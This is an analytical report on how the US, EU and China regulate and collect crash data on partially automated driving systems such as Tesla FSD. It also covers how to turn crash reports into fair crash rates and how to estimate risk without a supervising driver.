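A maker must notify the authority of a collision if someone needed medical assistance or if an air bag or similar protection deployed in the car it made. The duty applies if the system was on at the time or in the previous five seconds. The maker must give notice "as soon as practical" after it learns of the crash, then investigate and report "as soon as possible" whether the system was involved. Neither step has a deadline in days. If the system was a likely cause, the maker must also describe any fix it plans.

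The five-second window is much shorter than the 30-second window in the US General Order, so it could miss some crashes that the automation helped to cause. NHTSA examined in detail 55 crashes that followed an accidental override of Autopilot, and up to 12 of them happened five seconds or more after the override.

At least once a year, the maker must also report:

- the number of cars with the system and the distance they drove with it active
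- the safety-critical crashes it knows of
- how often the car responded to an unresponsive driver by starting to stop
- how often the system switched itself off, and whether the cause was a fault or a limit it had reached
- the share of the distance driven with the driver's chosen speed above the limit

Crashes are the only item on this list that the General Order also requires. An authority can use the distance driven to calculate a crash rate, and the count of stops for unresponsive drivers to see how often supervision failed without causing harm. But the annual report need not include interventions, such as a driver braking for a red light that the car has missed.

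Makers must also run a program to collect safety data from cars in use. This partly addresses Consumer Reports' objection that, under the US order, a company can avoid reporting crashes by not collecting data on them.

### The Dutch approval of FSD

RDW, the Dutch vehicle authority, approved FSD (Supervised) on April 10, 2026, according to The Next Web's *The Netherlands becomes the first European country to approve Tesla’s FSD Supervised* (2026). The original text of UN Regulation No. 171 does not cover hands-off driving or maneuvers that the car starts by itself, both of which FSD allows. Tesla therefore also relied on Article 39 of the EU's approval law, which allows exemptions for new technology. According to the Finnish authority Traficom, the applicant must show that its technology is at least as safe as the existing rules require.

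RDW's *Explanation of the type approval of FSD Supervised* describes more than 1,000 test runs that RDW carried out on tracks and public roads, in busy city traffic and extreme weather. RDW's data experts also reviewed Tesla's statistics, which compared test cars running FSD with recent Teslas without it. The test cars had driven 1.8 million km in Europe. Electrek reports that the program also included more than 13,000 ride-alongs with customers and over 4,500 track scenarios.

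A distance of 1.8 million km is too short to measure how often the cars crash, because at the rate Tesla reports for Australia and New Zealand, they would have about one collision. The approval probably depended mainly on how the car behaved in the tests and how well it monitored the driver.

In April, RDW claimed that strict driver monitoring made FSD "safer than other driver assistance systems". After a parliamentary debate on June 16, it claimed only that FSD was "at least as safe", which is closer to the legal test and easier to defend. According to the European Transport Safety Council (ETSC), a Brussels road-safety group, Reuters had reported the day before the debate that Tesla gave European regulators misleading safety data. NL Times' *Dutch regulator rejects claims Tesla misled regulators on self-driving safety data* (2026) reports that RDW denied the data was misleading. ETSC's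 *Letter to Minister on FSD Supervised* objects that no public evidence supports RDW's view that the system improves road safety. RDW treats some of what makers submit as commercially sensitive, so it can hardly settle the argument in public.

Under RDW's conditions, drivers may take their hands off the wheel but must be able to take over immediately, and the car temporarily locks out a driver who keeps failing to pay attention. For now, Tesla must report monthly instead of yearly. By June, nearly 40,000 Dutch Teslas with FSD had driven about 24 million km "without any relevant incidents". RDW doesn't explain what counts as relevant. If FSD was driving for all of that distance, the Australian rate would imply about 13 collisions, so RDW is probably leaving out minor ones.

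#### Speed limits and stricter monitoring

The approved version let drivers choose a margin of up to 50% above the speed limit, or 45 km/h in a 30 km/h zone. The original UN regulation bars drivers from setting such a margin by default, so Tesla presumably needed an exemption for this too. Germany got Tesla to accept a 10% limit before backing an EU-wide approval, according to Tesla Mag's *De +50 % à +10 %* (2026). RDW approved the change on November 3. The margin now returns to zero each time the car starts.

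RDW then approved an update that gives attention warnings earlier and requires drivers to hold the wheel at speeds above 130 km/h. UA.News' *Dutch regulator approves stricter Tesla driver monitoring* notes that Tesla has recently relaxed its reminders in the United States. Tesla still needs votes from European governments, so it has a good reason to accept limits that NHTSA could impose only through a recall.

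#### The other member states

Other EU countries can each recognize the Dutch approval while they wait for a joint decision. Belgium, Denmark, Estonia and Lithuania had done so by June 12, according to ETSC's *Tesla “FSD (Supervised)”* (2026). Croatia, the Czech Republic, Latvia, Slovakia and Slovenia followed by early November, and then Finland and Italy. Finland accepted the approval even though one of its officials, according to Dagens PS's *Därför kan Teslas FSD dröja i Europa*, had asked colleagues whether Tesla was really proposing hands-free driving on icy roads at 80 km/h. A Danish official, by contrast, was impressed by how FSD handled rush hour in Copenhagen.

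EU-wide approval needs at least 15 of the 27 states, representing 65% of the population. Prior (2026), in *Tesla (NASDAQ: TSLA) Sits Three EU Votes Short Of FSD Approval*, counts 12 states in favor, but they have less than 30% of the EU's population, and adding Germany would still leave the total under half. France and Sweden have withheld support because of speeding. The committee has postponed the vote more than once, and ETSC's *Q&A* (2026), published on December 1, gives December 15 as a possible date.

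The decision could affect more than Tesla. If the committee approves, the European Commission must propose changes to UN Regulation No. 171 itself, according to ETSC's *Ensuring transparent and inclusive EU policy making for assisted driving systems*. ETSC objects that the committee meets in private, so outsiders can't question the evidence. The UN has separately drafted amendments on hands-off driving and maneuvers started by the car. Norway's representative warned that these may bring Level 2 systems too close to automated driving, according to GlobalAutoRegs.

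### The Xiaomi SU7 crash

On the evening of March 29, 2025, a Xiaomi SU7 hit a concrete divider on an expressway in Tongling, in China's Anhui province, and caught fire. The crash killed three university students. Xiaomi gave its data to the police, according to Caixin's *Deadly Crash Casts Shadow Over Xiaomi’s EV Ambitions* (2025), and published part of the car's log within days.

The timeline below takes the earlier warnings from CarNewsChina's *First fatal accident involving Xiaomi SU7 claims three lives on Chinese highway* (2025) and the last seconds from KrASIA's *Three dead in SU7 crash* and Carscoops.

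| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 10:27:17 p.m. | The driver-assistance system is on, at 116 km/h |
| 10:28:17 | The car gives a mild distraction warning |
| 10:36:48 | The car tells the driver to hold the wheel |
| 10:44:24 | The car warns of an obstacle ahead and begins to brake |
| 10:44:25 | The driver takes over, steers 22 degrees left and presses the brake 31% |
| About 3 seconds later | The car hits the divider at 97 km/h |

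Roadworks had closed the lane and diverted traffic onto the opposite side of the road. If the three-second interval is right, the car was about 120 meters from the divider when it gave the warning. From 116 km/h, a driver who took one second to react and then braked hard would need about 108 meters to stop. A nearly perfect response might have prevented the crash, but the times are rounded, and if the impact came a second earlier, even that response would have been too late.

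The driver took over within about a second, which would have counted as a success in the Guangzhou simulator experiment. But takeovers alone don't prove that supervision works, because how much time the driver had left also matters. Xiaomi's timeline doesn't show when the car could first have detected the barriers, so we can't tell whether the system detected them late or detected them earlier and delayed the warning.

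### China's new rules

China had begun to tighten its rules before the crash. On February 28, 2025, the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology and the market regulator issued a notice that covered accident reports and required carmakers to file software updates with the authorities before sending them out. On April 16, the ministry called carmakers to a meeting and told them to test driver assistance thoroughly, make its limits clear and stop exaggerating in advertisements. These instructions were not law, but carmakers had good reason to comply because they need the ministry's permission to sell cars.

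The ministry published a draft of a mandatory standard for Level 2 systems on September 17, 2025, and took comments until November 15, according to SESEC, a European project that monitors Chinese standards. The draft specified that these systems are not autonomous, partly to curb marketing terms such as "zero takeover", according to China Daily's *China proposes national safety standards for level-2 driver assistance systems*. Tesla made a similar claim when it publicized a coast-to-coast trip without an intervention.

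China announced the final standard, GB 47955—2026, on July 2, 2026, and it will take effect on January 1, 2027. It covers single-lane, multi-lane, and navigation-assisted systems like the one in the SU7. According to Caixin's *China Sets Safety Requirements for Assisted Driving* (2026), the rules include requirements for data recording, how the car communicates with the driver, and user training. EVMagz reports that ministry officials also want the standard to guide incident investigations.

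The standard will affect most of the market. About 70% of new passenger cars in China this year have combined driver assistance, and over 30% have a version that can follow a navigation route, according to Gasgoo's *China issues safety requirements for combined ADAS systems in intelligent connected vehicles*. A separate standard for Levels 3 and 4 takes effect on July 1, 2027, according to Internet Info Agency's *China Issues First Mandatory National Standard for L3/L4 Autonomous Driving Systems* (2026).

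### The three systems compared

| | United States | European Union | China |
|---|---|---|---|
| Check before sale | None; makers certify their own cars | Audit and tests by a national authority | Government permission; mandatory Level 2 standard from 2027 |
| Crashes that makers must report | Death, hospital visit, air bag, or a collision with a pedestrian or other vulnerable road user | Injury needing medical assistance, or an air bag or similar protection in the maker's own car | Set by government notices |
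| Deadline | Five days after notice | As soon as practical | Set by government notices |
| Events without a crash | None | Yearly counts of system shutdowns and stops for unresponsive drivers | Standard includes rules on data recording |
| Driver monitoring | No specific federal rule, but NHTSA can seek a recall | Hands and eyes, with time limits | Standard includes rules on communicating with the driver |
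| Public access to data | Searchable crash file with key fields often hidden | Mostly summaries that the authority chooses to release | Mostly what companies and officials release |

European authorities may learn more than NHTSA about how a system performs, but the European public may learn less than Americans do. If the fatal stop-sign crash in New Jersey had happened in the Netherlands, Tesla would have had to investigate whether the software was involved and report the result to RDW, which would not have had to publish it. NHTSA's public file shows that driver assistance was engaged in the crash, but not what the software did. In China, the maker might publish a timeline precise to the second, as Xiaomi did under pressure after three deaths, but outsiders can't count on that for less serious crashes.

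## Turning reports into crash rates

European authorities receive the distance that cars drive with a Level 2 system on, but NHTSA collects only crash reports. Calculating a crash rate from those reports also requires the exposure, the distance over which the crashes happened, which usually only the carmaker knows.

### Why raw counts mislead

In *Tesla's record month*, Lambert (2026) counts 236 crashes in July 2026 that involved Tesla's driver assistance, 4 of them fatal. This was a record total, but mileage was probably also at a record high. The FSD fleet drove about a billion miles a month that summer, roughly three times its monthly average in the year to autumn 2025. The number of crashes could therefore have reached a record even if the crash rate per mile had fallen.

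Comparing makers by their number of reports is misleading for the same reason. Over twelve months, Tesla's customers drove about 9.5 billion miles with FSD in North America, while GM's drove nearly half a billion with Super Cruise. If every mile carried the same risk and both companies learned of all their crashes, Tesla would file about 95% of the two companies' reports. In practice, makers don't learn of all their crashes, and NHTSA warns against assuming that the reports are statistically representative.

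Lin, Guo and colleagues (2026) argue in *When Compliance Data Masquerades as Evaluation* that records collected for monitoring can be accurate and still be the wrong evidence for ranking systems. They want evaluators to choose the claim to test before deciding what to count, over what exposure and in which conditions. They also want evaluators to state who controls the data and who can check the result. The position paper presents no crash rates of its own, but its requirements are similar to the steps of a sound crash-rate calculation.

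### How to calculate a rate

The first step is to choose which events to count. Airbag deployments are a good choice because the car detects them automatically and nobody has to judge who was to blame. Counting only "at-fault" crashes is a poor choice because it requires that judgment, and it also makes companies' figures hard to compare. *New Tesla FSD safety data* (Koopman, 2025) reports that GM claimed zero at-fault crashes over 700 million hands-free miles. We can't compare that with Tesla's figures, which include crashes caused by other drivers.

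A comparison of crash rates should use the same definition of a crash for both groups. If we count airbag deployments in one group and tow-aways in the other, the ratio of the two rates will partly reflect how often cars need towing after crashes that don't set off an airbag.

The mileage used to calculate a crash rate has to cover the same cars, places and period as the crashes. Tesla's public counter passed 18 billion FSD miles in late November 2026, according to Amar Ujala's *टेस्ला एफएसडी की बड़ी छलांग*, but that total covers years of driving, including miles on old versions of the software. Dividing it by the 1,579 major collisions that Tesla recorded in a single year would give 11.4 million miles per collision, nearly twice the correct figure.

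Next, we have to match the roads, cars and drivers as closely as the data allow, because some miles are much more dangerous than others.

The last step is to state the uncertainty. Crashes are rare and irregular, so a count of *n* crashes has a 95% margin of error of roughly 2/√*n*, which is 5% for 1,579 crashes and 20% for 100. The formula is too crude for very small counts, but an exact calculation shows that the four fatal crashes in July are consistent with a long-run average of one to ten a month. These margins cover only chance, so a badly matched comparison can still be wrong even when its margin is small.

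#### A hypothetical road-mix adjustment

The numbers in this table are invented. They show what can happen when people use a system mainly on highways, where crashes are less frequent.

| | Highway miles | City miles | Highway crashes | City crashes | All crashes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Driving by hand | 40 million | 60 million | 8 | 48 | 56 |
| Driving with the system | 80 million | 20 million | 14 | 14 | 28 |
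| Driving by hand on the system's mix of roads | 80 million | 20 million | 16 | 16 | 32 |

Suppose cars using the system and cars driven by hand each cover 100 million miles, and the system's cars have 28 crashes while the others have 56. Most of that difference comes from where the cars were driven. People driving by hand crash once every 5 million miles on highways and once every 1.25 million in cities. At those rates, they would have had 32 crashes on the roads where the system was used. Adjusted for road type, driving by hand leads to 32/28, or about 1.14, times as many crashes as using the system, rather than twice as many.

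In general, we multiply the hand-driven crash rate on each type of road by the system's mileage there, add up the results, and divide by the number of crashes the system actually had.

### Tesla's published comparison

Tesla updates its safety report every quarter, using data from the previous twelve months. Tesla Mag copied these North American figures from Tesla's page on October 27, 2026. A major collision is one that sets off an airbag or another single-use restraint. Active safety features include automatic emergency braking and collision warnings.

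| Group | Miles per major collision | FSD's apparent advantage |
|---|---|---|
| Teslas with FSD engaged | 6,006,200 | |
| Hand-driven Teslas with active safety features | 2,031,221 | 3.0 times |
| Hand-driven Teslas without them (built before 2014) | 845,915 | 7.1 times |
| US average, as Tesla estimates it | 660,164 | 9.1 times |

The advantage was smaller in the figures that circulated a month earlier. Teslarati's *Tesla plans big safety improvements for Full Self-Driving v15* (2026) gives 5.1 to 5.7 million miles per crash with FSD, about 2.1 million for hand-driven Teslas with active safety features, and about 699,000 for the US average. By those figures, Teslas using FSD travel seven to eight times as far per crash as the US average, but only 2.4 to 2.7 times as far as the hand-driven Teslas.

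A small part of the later increase comes from a change in the US average that Tesla used for comparison. The average was 698,781 miles in the first edition of the report, according to Tesla North's *Tesla Adds Real-Time FSD Miles Counter With Big Safety Claims* (2025), and about 660,000 by the time FSD had passed 8.2 billion miles, according to Drive Tesla Canada's *Tesla Releases New FSD Safety Stats After Crossing 8.2 Billion Miles Driven*. That change alone raises FSD's advantage over the average by about 6%.

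The headline figure of 9.1 is the product of three factors. Old Teslas go 1.3 times as far between major collisions as the average US vehicle, newer manually driven Teslas go 2.4 times as far as old ones, and Teslas with FSD engaged go 3.0 times as far as newer manually driven ones. Only the last factor involves FSD, and the other two multiply to about 3.1, so a newer Tesla's owner who never used FSD would still look about three times as safe as the average US driver.

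#### How Tesla estimates the US average

The US government doesn't publish a crash rate that matches Tesla's definition. Tesla therefore takes the distance driven by all US vehicles and divides it by the estimated number of vehicles in police-reported crashes where at least one passenger vehicle was towed. This count includes vehicles whose airbags never deployed and vehicles that were driven away when only the other vehicle was towed. US Senators Edward Markey and Richard Blumenthal complained to NHTSA about this mismatch in a letter published by Markey's office (2026). Citing a Reuters investigation, they argue that Tesla could have used a separate federal category for airbag crashes.

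The senators also object that the average US car is much older than the average Tesla and lacks many modern safety features. That is a good reason to ignore the nine-times figure when judging FSD. However, some errors may bias the comparison against Tesla. Tesla cites an official estimate that police never hear of 32% of injury crashes, and leaving those crashes out makes the US average look too safe.

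Tesla also compares crash rates separately for highways and other roads, but federal data don't provide a matching split. Tesla therefore assumes that the US rate varies between highways and other roads in the same proportion as the rate for hand-driven Teslas. The separate comparisons with the US average are then just the comparisons with hand-driven Teslas multiplied by a constant, so they add no new information about where FSD does well.

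### Adjusting for the roads

Tesla calls the comparison within its own fleet "the most direct and statistically valid", and the company is right to prefer it to a comparison with the US average. The cars have similar sensors and send their data through the same systems, and Tesla counts collisions in both groups regardless of blame. Koopman also thinks the relevant comparison is FSD on versus FSD off.

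The mix of roads still differs. Tesla's European dossier gives North American miles and major collisions by road type for January to October 2025. The FSD figures cover only cars with Hardware 4, Tesla's newer computer. Arterials are main roads for through traffic, urban collectors are busy streets within towns, and local access roads are mostly residential.

| Type of road | Share of FSD miles | Share of hand-driven miles | FSD collisions per million miles | Hand-driven collisions per million miles |
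|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highway | 63% | 46% | 0.118 | 0.213 |
| Arterial | 11% | 10% | 0.144 | 0.459 |
| Urban collector | 22% | 33% | 0.383 | 0.760 |
| Local access | 4% | 11% | 0.597 | 0.999 |

Without any adjustment, the hand-driven cars had 2.5 times as many major collisions per mile as the cars with FSD engaged. At the rates in the table, people driving by hand on FSD's mix of roads would have had about 752 major collisions, compared with 382 for the cars with FSD engaged. Adjusting for the mix of roads therefore lowers the ratio to 2.0, with a range of roughly 1.8 to 2.2 if chance were the only source of error.

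The same adjustment would reduce the newest figure, but by less, because highways now make up a smaller share of FSD miles (58%). If the hand-driven rates on each type of road haven't changed much since 2025, the advantage would fall from 3.0 to roughly 2.5.

### When drivers choose to switch FSD on

Crash risk can vary widely from mile to mile, even on the same type of road. Tesla concedes in its dossier that the fleet comparison doesn't control for weather, traffic, time of day or the difficulty of the situation, and that these may influence when drivers use FSD. Koopman suspects that FSD is used for easier miles, because drivers turn it off, or it turns itself off, in conditions such as sun glare.

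Suppose, for example, that 10% of hand-driven miles are in difficult conditions that make a crash ten times as likely. The average hand-driven mile then has 0.9 + 0.1 × 10, or 1.9, times the crash risk of an easy mile. If people used FSD only for easy miles, it would look 1.9 times as safe as driving by hand even if it made no difference to safety. People do use FSD at night and in the rain, but if difficult miles are a smaller share of FSD driving than of hand driving, that could still account for a good part of the twofold advantage.

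The drivers and cars may also differ. Hand-driven miles include those of owners who never use FSD, and these owners may be younger, live in busier places or have older cars. Tesla could remove much of this difference by comparing major collisions under FSD only with those during hand driving in Hardware 4 cars whose owners had enabled FSD, as it did in a separate study of lane changes. It would be better still to compare the same person's driving with and without FSD on the same roads.

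There is also evidence that FSD itself accounts for some of the advantage. On urban collectors, its rate of major collisions fell by 43% from 2024 to 2025, while its mileage on those streets grew more than fivefold. The rate for hand-driven Teslas fell by 2%. If FSD's advantage came entirely from drivers choosing easy miles, it isn't obvious why it would have grown so much as more people used the system. The major new version of the software that Tesla released at the end of 2024 is a more natural explanation. The evidence is weaker on other roads. FSD's rate fell by similar amounts on the other two types of non-highway road and rose by 17% on highways, but all three changes could be due to chance.

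### Takeovers just before a crash

Tesla attributes a collision to FSD if the system was on at any point in the five seconds before impact. This is stricter than counting only crashes in which FSD was still driving, and it attributes some of the driver's mistakes to FSD. But Koopman points out that people can take much longer than five seconds to deal with an unexpected danger. If FSD enters the wrong lane and the driver takes over, then crashes six seconds later while trying to get out of it, Tesla counts the crash as manual driving.

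Leaving out crashes that happen after Tesla's window probably has a modest effect. At most about a fifth of the accidental-override crashes in NHTSA's Autopilot review happened that late. If the same share of FSD's crashes fell outside the window, including them would reduce the road-adjusted advantage from 2.0 to about 1.6. Tesla could also publish the rate for NHTSA's 30-second window.

The lane-change study gives another reason to look closely at takeovers. Tesla counted 8 minor collisions in 163 million highway lane changes with FSD, and 528 in 106 million by hand. The rate per lane change was about 100 times higher by hand, although the rate of minor collisions on highways as a whole differs only about twofold. FSD may be exceptionally good at changing lanes, since its cameras cover the blind spots. But drivers may also take the wheel when a lane change goes wrong, and Tesla may then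 count the maneuver as hand-driven. Tesla's published explanation doesn't settle this.

Tesla's data can also miss crashes that destroy a car's ability to send it. Koopman knows of several fatal crashes in which Tesla said it never received any data, and he argues that such gaps favor FSD. They do favor it in the comparison with the US average, which relies on police reports, but they should mostly cancel out in comparisons within Tesla's fleet, because hand-driven cars also lose data in severe crashes.

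### Tesla's European figures

Tesla's claims for Europe are more favorable. In July 2026, it claimed 5.2 times fewer collisions than manual driving over 65 million km in five countries, according to zecar. *Tesla opens its FSD Supervised evidence dashboard* (Alvarez, 2026) reports that by September the claim was 4.1 times fewer over 102 million km. Teslarati gives a figure of 3.5 times fewer for the Netherlands alone.

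The drop from 5.2 to 4.1 may be due to chance. If European drivers using FSD crash about as often as Tesla reports for Australia and New Zealand, they would have about 57 collisions in 102 million km. Given the margin of error on that count, the advantage could be anywhere from about 3.2 to 5.3.

Road mix matters here too. At least 64% of the FSD distance in the July figures was on highways, whereas hand-driven Teslas in Europe cover about 40% of their distance on highways, according to mileage in the dossier. If Tesla's headline ratio doesn't account for this, and crash rates vary by road roughly as they do in North America, adjusting for road mix would lower the ratio from 4.1 to a little over 3. That would still be a larger advantage than in the North American data. Possible reasons include the stricter monitoring of European drivers and the habits of the first people to try the system.

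Tesla also reports that its own test drivers covered 793,000 miles in eight European countries without a collision caused by FSD. Like the test distance that RDW reviewed, this is too short to show much. Even cars that crashed as often as manually driven Teslas in North America would have about a one-in-five chance of covering that distance without a collision.

### Checks by outsiders

Tesla froze its dossier's dataset in October 2025 and spent several months checking it with RDW, the Dutch authority. They removed duplicate collisions and verified whether FSD had been on. These checks make simple counting errors less likely, but they don't make the two groups of drivers more alike.

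Others have used NHTSA's file, with mixed success. *Tesla FSD and Robotxis Become Less Safe Than Humans* (Motorhead, 2026) counts Tesla crashes with airbag deployments in the first nine months of 2026: 414 off the highway, up 186% from a year earlier, and 536 on highways, up 160%. Motorhead concludes that FSD has become less safe.

The mileage doesn't support that conclusion. Tesla's reports cover about 3.65 billion FSD miles in the November 2025 edition and 9.48 billion in the October 2026 edition. Motorhead puts the non-highway share at 36% in the first and 42% in the second, so non-highway miles tripled while highway miles grew by a factor of 2.3. Crashes per mile fell by about 6% off the highway and rose by about 11% on it. These changes are too small to mean much, because the periods don't quite match and the NHTSA file also includes Autopilot crashes. Motorhead also claims that Tesla's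 own reports show a decline, but the average distance between major collisions rose from 5.1 to 6.0 million miles between the same two editions.

The two sources are hard to reconcile. Motorhead's count of 950 crashes in NHTSA data over nine months works out to about 1,270 a year, whereas Tesla reports 1,579 major collisions with FSD alone. The NHTSA number should be higher, because it includes Autopilot and allows a longer gap between the system disengaging and the crash. Tesla's figure also covers Canada and Mexico and includes crashes that deployed restraints other than airbags, which may explain the difference. Outsiders can't check this without the software version, which Tesla usually withholds.

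#### Insurers' data

Insurance claims are attractive evidence because they don't depend on a carmaker's telemetry or its definition of a collision. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research group funded by US insurers, publishes losses by make and model. Koopman describes Tesla's record for injury and medical claims as lackluster, and notes that the IIHS regards systems like FSD as convenience rather than safety features.

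These records are a poor test of FSD, however, because they combine all the driving done in a given model. In 2025, FSD accounted for perhaps a tenth of the miles driven in Teslas. If it had halved crashes in those miles, total claims would have fallen by only about 5%, and other differences between models and their owners could easily hide a change that small. The records do cast doubt on the idea, suggested by the comparison with the US average, that Teslas are several times safer than other cars.

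An insurer could run a much better test by comparing claims from the same owners before and after they started using FSD. It would need to know how far each owner drove with the system on. Zurich Australia already considers FSD use when it sets premiums, so it may eventually have the data to do this.

### What the rate measures

Teslas with FSD engaged and a driver supervising have about half as many major collisions per mile as hand-driven Teslas on the same types of road. This is fairly certain unless Tesla's data are badly wrong. It is less clear how much of the difference is due to FSD. Easier conditions probably explain some of it, and late takeovers a little, but the improvement on city streets makes it unlikely that they explain all of it.

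The rate also depends on the drivers, who prevent some of the collisions FSD would otherwise have. It is therefore most useful to an owner who supervises about as well as the average FSD user. It could be far too optimistic for someone who plans to answer messages while using FSD. Tesla's published collision rates don't separate attentive drivers from distracted ones.

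## Estimating the risk without a driver from supervised driving

To estimate how often a partially automated car would crash with nobody supervising it, we have to separate the system's errors from the driver's corrections. A simple model does this with three quantities:

- *e* is the rate, per mile, of system errors that would end in a crash if nobody acted.
- *m* is the share of those errors that the supervisor misses.
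- *b* is the rate of crashes that neither the system nor the supervisor could prevent, such as those in which another driver runs into the back of a car waiting at a light.

The crash rate is *em* + *b* with a supervisor and *e* + *b* without one. The term *em* comes from Koopman and Osyk's *Safety Argument Considerations for Public Road Testing of Autonomous Vehicles* (2019). They were writing about companies' test cars but thought a similar approach could work for advanced systems sold to the public.

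Suppose that *b* is zero and a supervised fleet has one crash every 5 million miles.

| Share of dangerous errors the driver catches | Miles per crash with a driver | Miles per crash without one |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 5 million | 500,000 |
| 99% | 5 million | 50,000 |
| 99.9% | 5 million | 5,000 |

The supervised record is the same in every row, although the software in the last row makes dangerous errors 100 times as often as the software in the first.

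The difference between the crash rates with and without a driver is smaller if some of the supervised crashes were unavoidable. If nine in ten were unavoidable and drivers caught 99% of the dangerous errors, the car would crash about once every 460,000 miles without a driver, instead of once every 50,000.

The unsupervised rate, *e* + *b*, equals the supervised rate plus *e*(1 − *m*), the rate of crashes that supervisors prevent. If we can count the prevented crashes, we don't need to know *m* or *b* separately.

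Drivers would not have to prevent many crashes for FSD alone to be less safe than hand driving. Adjusted for road type, hand-driven Teslas have about 2.5 times as many major collisions per mile as Teslas with FSD engaged. If we take that ratio at face value, FSD alone would be at least as safe as hand driving only if drivers prevented no more than 1.5 major collisions for each one that happened. Tesla recorded 1,579 in twelve months, so the limit would be about 2,400 prevented collisions, or one every 4 million miles. If one in 500 of Tesla's 1.74 million FSD customers prevented a major collision in a year, the total would exceed that limit. No single owner could find this out from experience, because someone who drove 10,000 miles a year with FSD would need 400 years to cover 4 million miles.

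### What the model leaves out

Supervisors prevent crashes, but they also cause some. In October 2018, a test car belonging to Waymo, the driverless-taxi company, was driving itself at about 21 mph in Mountain View, California, when a car in the next lane began to move over to get around a truck. According to Waymo's crash report (2018), the test driver took control and started to change lanes, and the test car collided with a motorcycle that was overtaking on that side. The motorcyclist went to hospital. Waymo's *the very human challenge of safe driving* (2018) describes a simulation in which the software, left in control, slowed down, moved over slightly within its lane and avoided the collision. Waymo had an interest in that result, but supervisors do make such mistakes. The drivers who accidentally switched off Autopilot's steering are another example. Crashes caused by supervisors wouldn't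 happen without them, so the model slightly overstates the risk of driving without a supervisor.

Drivers also miss some kinds of error much more often than others. Suppose a car makes two kinds of error, both of which cause a crash unless the driver corrects them. It swerves once every 10 million miles, and the driver fails to correct half of the swerves. It runs a red light once every 100,000 miles, and the driver fails to correct one in 200 of these errors. The two kinds cause equal numbers of crashes with the driver present, but red lights would cause 100 times as many as swerves without the driver. An engineer who studied only the supervised crashes could spend half the available effort on swerves, which would cause only about 1% of these crashes in a driverless car.

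Drivers can also miss a larger share of dangerous errors as the software improves, because they become complacent, which *Level 2 Automated Vehicle Safety* treats as inevitable with more advanced systems. If dangerous errors fell from one every 10,000 miles to one every 100,000, but the share that drivers miss rose from 1% to 5%, the supervised crash rate would only halve despite the tenfold improvement in the software. If the share missed rose to 20%, the supervised crash rate would double.

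Finally, a driverless car may not behave like the supervised one. Its maker can program it to slow down in situations where the supervised version would not, or keep it to streets it handles well. Both would lower *e*. But the driverless car may also have to stop when it can't continue, which creates a risk a supervised car mostly avoids by handing control to the driver.

### Counting interventions

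The simplest way to estimate how many crashes drivers prevent is to count how often they take over. This overcounts, because drivers also take over for reasons other than preventing a crash. *Driver Takeovers and Longitudinal Responses Analysis from Naturalistic Driving* (2026) examines 308 cases in which a system disengaged while the car was closing on the vehicle ahead. Of these, 209 began with the driver braking and 18 with steering alone. Another 15 began with the driver pressing the accelerator, which is unlikely to have been an attempt to avoid hitting the vehicle ahead. In 54 cases, the only recorded input came more than two seconds before the system disengaged, and in 12 there was no recorded input, so the system may have switched itself off. The 209 cases that began with braking were not necessarily close to a crash either.

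A count of disengagements can also be too low. It leaves out corrections that don't switch the system off, such as pressing the accelerator to end needless braking. Some drivers may avoid taking over to keep an intervention-free streak.

The crowdsourced tracker's figure for version 14 is one critical disengagement every 1,950 miles, but we can learn little from this count without knowing how many of the disengagements prevented a major collision. It seems unlikely that all of them did, because FSD drivers would then be catching 99.97% of the errors that would otherwise lead to one, and drivers reacted slowly in crash investigations and simulators. If one in 100 prevented a major collision, FSD alone would have one about every 190,000 miles. At one in 1,000, the distance would be about 1.5 million miles, not far short of the 2 million that hand-driven Teslas cover between major collisions.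 To choose between these estimates, we need to know what would have happened if the driver hadn't acted.

### Replaying takeovers in simulation

In counterfactual simulation, engineers replay a takeover on a computer without the human's intervention to investigate what would have happened. *Waymo Public Road Safety Performance Data* (Schwall, Daniel and colleagues, 2020) describes how Waymo did this with takeovers from 6.1 million miles that its cars drove around Phoenix in 2019 with trained operators at the wheel.

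Waymo gave its software the car's position, speed and sensor recordings from the moment of the takeover and simulated where the car would have gone. It then checked whether this path overlapped with anyone else's recorded path. An overlap didn't necessarily mean a crash, because other people might have reacted differently to the simulated car. For example, the software might have slowed for a pedestrian who wasn't going to cross, while the real operator took over and kept going. The car behind never had to brake, so replaying its recorded path would show it hitting the back of the simulated car. In such cases, Waymo ran the simulation again with a model of how a human driver would brake or swerve.

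The simulated car touched something in only 27 disengagements, less than 0.1% of the total, so there must have been more than 27,000 disengagements. Counting each one as a prevented crash would have overestimated the number of prevented crashes by a factor of at least 1,000.

Waymo's cars also had 20 actual contacts, one of them during 65,000 miles of driving without an operator. The other 19 happened with operators in the cars. Without those operators, there would have been about 46 contacts, or 2.4 times as many. Most of the 47 actual and simulated contacts were minor, but eight were severe enough to set off an air bag in one of the vehicles, and five of these eight were simulated. Operators may therefore have been more useful in preventing serious crashes than minor ones, but the numbers are too small to be sure.

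The multiple is low mainly because of *b*. In fourteen of the actual contacts, another driver rear-ended the Waymo, usually at low speed, and an operator can do little to prevent that. Even if an operator had caught nearly every other problem, the total would have fallen by only a little more than half.

Schwall and colleagues call such simulations informative but not definitive, and their results depend heavily on how they model other road users. In one case, a car was coming the wrong way down the Waymo's lane at night. Waymo cautiously assumed that the other driver was too impaired or tired to swerve, so in the simulation the car hit the stopped Waymo at 29 mph. But the method will miss crashes if simulated drivers usually react faster than real ones. Waymo gave each simulated driver a single fixed response, although real people's reaction times vary, and its models are proprietary, so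 outsiders can't easily check them.

A computer can also generate the dangerous situations itself. *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part I* (2026) surrounds the car with simulated drivers who make human mistakes, and adjusts the frequency of those mistakes until the mix of crash types matches real statistics. About 41% of the mistakes are failures to recognize a hazard, and 33% are bad decisions. The method assumes that a mistake made twice as often causes twice as many crashes. It should be good for testing how well a car copes with other people's errors. It is probably less useful for finding the car's own errors, such as misreading an oddly mounted traffic light, unless the simulated camera images are very realistic.

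Tesla doesn't appear to have published a count of simulated crashes for FSD. Its fleet produces far more takeovers than Waymo's test cars did, so we would learn much more from replaying even a random sample of a few hundred thousand of them in this way than we do from the total mileage.

### Running the software without control

A maker can also run its software in the background while a human drives. The software receives the camera images and plans a path, but its commands don't reach the wheel or the pedals. Tesla has called this "shadow mode". If a driver stops at a red light that the software was planning to go through, the maker has found an error without putting anyone at risk, and finding it didn't depend on how closely someone was supervising the software. Tesla owners still drive enough miles by hand that even rare errors would show up.

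This method overcounts because the software and the driver often disagree even when both are right. One may change lanes before a slow truck and the other after it. The driver may also be the one making the mistake.

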